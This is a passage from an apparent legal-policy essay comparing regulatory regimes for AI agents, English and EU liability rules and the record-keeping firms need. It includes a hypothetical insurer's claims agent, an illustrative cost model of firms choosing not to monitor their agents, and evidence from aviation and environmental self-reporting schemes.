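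In 2017, one of the tax authority's own legal advisers had already written a memo saying that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The national ombudsman also published a report in 2017, on 232 families, and recommended compensation. Neither the adviser nor the ombudsman could order it. The Dutch data protection authority could impose fines, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. But the state was paying the fine to itself, so the threat was weaker than the same fine would be to a company.

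### The regimes side by side

The table puts the financial, vehicle and public-sector rules next to the two European laws. The entry for American banks follows the 2011 guidance.

| Regime | Who answers | What the duty depends on | Record | Who checks, and when | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company that decides how to use the data | Result on paper, diligence in practice; procedure for automated decisions | Impact assessment before risky uses | Data protection authority, usually after a warning | Fine, but the use of data may still be lawful |
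| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Provider and deployer | Mostly care and procedure | Automatic logs; impact assessment for some uses | Provider before sale, national authority later | Fine |
| UK Senior Managers regime | A named manager, as well as the firm | Reasonable steps | Statement of responsibilities | Regulators, at appointment and after a problem | Possible action against the firm; the manager has less to support a defence |
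| US model risk guidance | The bank's board and senior managers | Care and procedure | Inventory, documentation and validation reports | Independent validators before use, bank examiners later | Criticism from examiners, but no set penalty |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (full scheme planned for 2027) | Self-driving entity, or operator if nobody is in charge | Whether the vehicle meets a safety standard; care in operating it | Data set by regulations and authorisations | Government before use and throughout; inspectors after incidents | Fine or loss of authorisation; hiding safety information can be a crime |
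| Canada's Directive | The official in charge of the programme | Procedure | Published impact assessment | The department itself; independent experts above level I | Pressure from the Treasury Board, but no fine |

An accountability architecture would repeat much of the Senior Managers regime. For a British insurer, a new document naming an "AI owner" would duplicate the statement of responsibilities, and would do harm if it named someone else. The regime lacks detail below the level of the manager: the agent's terms, a record of each payment and the fraud checks behind it, and a regular test of whether anyone can stop the agent. These would also be the manager's best evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

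A bank that follows model risk guidance already has independent testing and a model inventory, so a second review by an AI committee would mostly add delay. The bank would gain more from giving customers a way to object, because the guidance protects the bank from bad models but offers little to customers who are wrongly refused because of one.

An insurer can also use its GDPR impact assessment to give its reasons for letting the agent act. It would need to add a named person and a record of individual decisions. The AI Act will require logs and trained overseers for the uses it lists, but it won't require an insurer to give reasons for the limits it sets.

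Of these rules, the Automated Vehicles Act needs the fewest additions. It already distinguishes the company responsible for the software from the one responsible for the journey, gives the person in the driver's seat legal protection, and requires approval before a vehicle is used. Regulations under the Act could still give people injured in a crash the right to see the data about it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already names a responsible official and requires an assessment before a system is used. It needs a reviewer outside the department, not another questionnaire. The reviewer should be able to check the answers in the assessment and keep the system switched off until they are accurate.

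## What the record does in court, and what it tempts firms to do

When every check fails and someone is hurt, that person may sue, and both sides will want the records. Suppose the hypothetical claims agent overlooks the third page of the policyholder's letter and leaves her claim in the ordinary queue. Her father's oxygen machine has no power for two days, and an ambulance takes him to hospital. He has no contract with the insurer, so in England he would probably sue for negligence.

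He would have to show that the insurer owed him a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable insurer would have, that this caused his injury, and that such an injury was foreseeable. A court might well find that the insurer owed him no duty. If it found a duty, much of the case would depend on what a reasonable insurer would have done with what this insurer knew or should have known.

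The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in final form in July 2026, is the fullest guide to how English courts might handle such claims. The taskforce is a government-backed group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement isn't binding, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will consider it. The statement concludes that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most harm from AI. For false statements by chatbots, it suggests looking for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

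If a court treated the claims agent the same way, the insurer's records could help either side. They might show that the head of claims had tested the agent on letters about medical equipment and added a search for words such as "oxygen", which failed because of a spelling mistake. The insurer could then argue that it had taken reasonable care. But if they show that somebody proposed adding the search at a cost of £2,000 and the head of claims refused, the father would have much of the evidence he needs. Without records, the court would have to decide what the insurer should have foreseen, and the court would already know about the ambulance.

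The insurer might reply that nobody can predict what an AI agent will overlook. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that under the taskforce's analysis, a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. Test results showing that the agent often missed details on later pages would defeat that argument.

A company is less likely to succeed by blaming the agent's autonomy. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually don't break the chain of causation. California has gone further with a law, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). A company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, so its records matter as much as before.

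The father must also prove that the agent's oversight made a difference. The taskforce suggests experiments, such as simulations that compare different inputs. If somebody kept the letter and the right version of the model, his expert could move the sentence about the oxygen machine to the first page and see whether the agent then gave the claim priority.

### When taking care is no defence

The family whose honest roof claim the agent refused can recover the £4,000 without proving negligence. The insurer promised to pay valid claims, so it owes the money however well it tested the agent. Its reasons for refusing matter mainly if the family also wants damages for late payment, because British insurers have a defence to those damages if they had reasonable grounds to dispute the claim.

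Some organisations also owe duties that they can't pass to a supplier. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to an injured patient even if it took all reasonable steps. Its records wouldn't defeat the patient's claim, but they could help it recover some of the compensation from the developer.

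The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If the father lived in Dublin, he could claim against the agent's provider, which counts as the manufacturer. If the insurer had developed the agent for its own use, the insurer would be the manufacturer.

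The injured person would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Listing possible dangers in the manual doesn't make a defective product safe.

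The provider's record of careful testing therefore loses most of its value as a defence. The provider can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so the provider can't excuse itself by saying it never looked for the defect.

The provider's records may be more useful to the father, because the directive gives him a way to obtain them:

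1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
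4. The provider can try to rebut this presumption.

Even after disclosure, the case may be too technical for the claimant to prove. If he faces excessive difficulty and shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one. It can presume the link between the defect and his injury in the same way.

The phrase "at its disposal" leaves a loophole, because a provider that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, and the directive doesn't itself require a log. A court would also presume a defect if the provider had broken a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage. The AI Act's postponed logging rules might count as mandatory safety rules, but they probably won't cover the claims agent.

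Logs may also be deleted before an injured person sues. The AI Act requires them to be kept for at least six months, but the person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. They generally lose the right to sue after ten years.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, such as a family's photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, so it wouldn't help with a refused roof claim.

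In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Commission announced it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. It formally did so that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). People who bring fault-based claims about AI must therefore rely on national law.

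Britain isn't bound by the new directive. Its 1987 strict liability law generally covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats software.

### When nobody kept a record

English courts have a partial remedy for missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's worker had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had failed to measure the noise. The trial judge found for the employer, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision because of that failure, according to Insurance Post's *Law report*. As Mandagere explains, if a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, the court will view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

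The taskforce thinks a court could do the same if an application developer should have recorded certain inputs but didn't. A court has much less reason to hold missing records against a firm that had no duty to keep them, so a law that specifies what to record also makes this remedy easier to use.

### Who may have nobody to sue

The lawyer Rossini argued in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026) that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The English position supports this, since the taskforce considers it unlikely that the developer of a general-purpose model owes a duty to people harmed by unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman describes the companies that build applications on these models as a "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.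 Small companies in this position may be unable to pay their customers.

Lawyers read the taskforce's view of autonomy differently. Pinsent Masons reports that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman emphasises the taskforce's warning that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at the highest levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both could be right if greater autonomy strengthens the case for making the developer pay but makes it harder to prove what the developer did wrong.

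The final statement offers some help when several firms are at fault. Normally the father would have to show that he would not have been harmed if a particular firm had not been careless. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it couldn't sometimes be enough to show that each firm's breach materially contributed to the harm.

In the United States, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Weil argued in a 2024 paper that the worst AI disasters could be too large for any company to pay for. He proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster, to give companies a reason to prevent one.

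### Whether paperwork excuses harm

If records can show that a firm took care, a firm might produce them mainly for that purpose. The hypothetical insurer could commission a 60-page risk assessment, file it unread, and bring it to court when the father sues.

Courts can look behind such documents. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still found the owner at fault, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. English courts usually accept a practice that a responsible body of professionals would follow, but can reject it if it has no logical basis.

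A warning to users may not protect a company either. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves. The taskforce, however, thinks a company may be less responsible for a chatbot's statement if the company clearly presents it as unreviewed AI output.

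Still, Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) found that judges in American employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 increasingly treated grievance procedures and similar policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the policies worked. Judges deferred most when they had to decide something they couldn't observe directly, such as an employer's motives, and a claims agent's reasoning is just as hard to observe.

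Lawmakers can also create the shield deliberately through a safe harbour, a rule that protects firms that meet certain conditions. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognised cybersecurity framework. This encourages companies to adopt a framework, but a customer whose data was stolen may get nothing. When an AI agent causes harm, it would be fairer to reduce a careful firm's fine but not the victim's compensation.

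### Whether firms would rather not know

Reed and colleagues have the opposite worry, that monitoring creates evidence against the firm that does it. A regulator can use a monitoring report to show that an insurer knew about a problem, instead of asking whether it should have known. The same report can be evidence under several laws. A bank whose monitoring finds that its agent discriminates may have breached financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act at once. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms will naturally prefer not to know, though they don't measure how often firms make that choice.

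An experiment by Kip Viscusi (2000) gives them some support. He told mock jurors about a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. Jurors awarded punitive damages even when the company had weighed the cost against the lives at risk, and they awarded more when it had placed a higher value on each life. English judges, who decide most civil cases without a jury, might react differently.

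A simple calculation shows when the insurer would save money by not monitoring the invented agent. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it misreads a policy term and wrongly refuses £500,000 of claims. Monitoring costs £20,000 and would catch the error after £100,000 of refusals. The insurer would then pay the families that £100,000, plus a £200,000 fine because its own report proves the breach. Without monitoring, the families realise something is wrong only half the time, and can prove it in a fifth of those cases. If they prove it, the insurer pays the full £500,000 and the same fine.

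With monitoring, the insurer's expected cost is £20,000 + 20% × £300,000 = £80,000. Without it, the cost is 20% × 10% × £700,000 = £14,000, while the families lose £90,000 a year on average. Three changes in the law would alter these figures:

| Rule | Cost if the insurer monitors | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | £80,000 | £14,000 |
| Monitoring records are mandatory: a one-in-four chance each year of a £200,000 fine for having none | £80,000 | £64,000 |
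| Adverse inference: without records, the insurer loses to every family that suspects an error | £80,000 | £70,000 |
| Credit for self-reporting: no fine if the insurer reports the error and pays the families | £40,000 | £14,000 |
| Mandatory records and credit | £40,000 | £64,000 |
| All three | £40,000 | £120,000 |

With these figures, no single rule makes monitoring the cheaper choice, but any two together do. The adverse inference isn't enough on its own because it can't help families who never suspect an error. Credit for self-reporting reduces the cost to a firm of knowing about its errors, but doesn't increase the cost of remaining ignorant of them.

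The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The calculation leaves out the insurer's reputation and the senior manager's need to show reasonable steps, both of which favour monitoring. It also assumes that whatever the insurer finds becomes known. An insurer that monitored, fixed the error quietly and told nobody would avoid paying the fine and the families, unless an employee reported it.

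The taskforce thinks a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already issued software updates to reduce a danger, which could similarly discourage developers from issuing them. A&O Shearman expects other pressures to outweigh this, because failing to fix a known danger makes an injury more likely and could itself be negligent.

### What happened when reporting became safer

Aviation offers some evidence that people report more when they have less to fear. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service, wrote in 2003 that the service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The new system also collected reports of minor incidents, so the figures aren't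 fully comparable, and they don't show how many accidents the system prevented.

The American scheme, which began in 1976, sends pilots' reports to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish the pilots. NASA removes the pilots' names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but crimes and accidents are excluded.

Controllers and pilots mostly report as individuals, so companies are a closer comparison for the insurer. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them. In a later study, they found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance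 and had better environmental records. These results fit the calculation for the insurer, in which credit worked only when ignorance was also risky.

Self-reporting may still miss the worst problems. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the same policy tended to be minor and often concerned paperwork. A financial regulator that relied on insurers' own reports might likewise hear about a missing test certificate but not about a misread policy term that cost 125 families £4,000 each.
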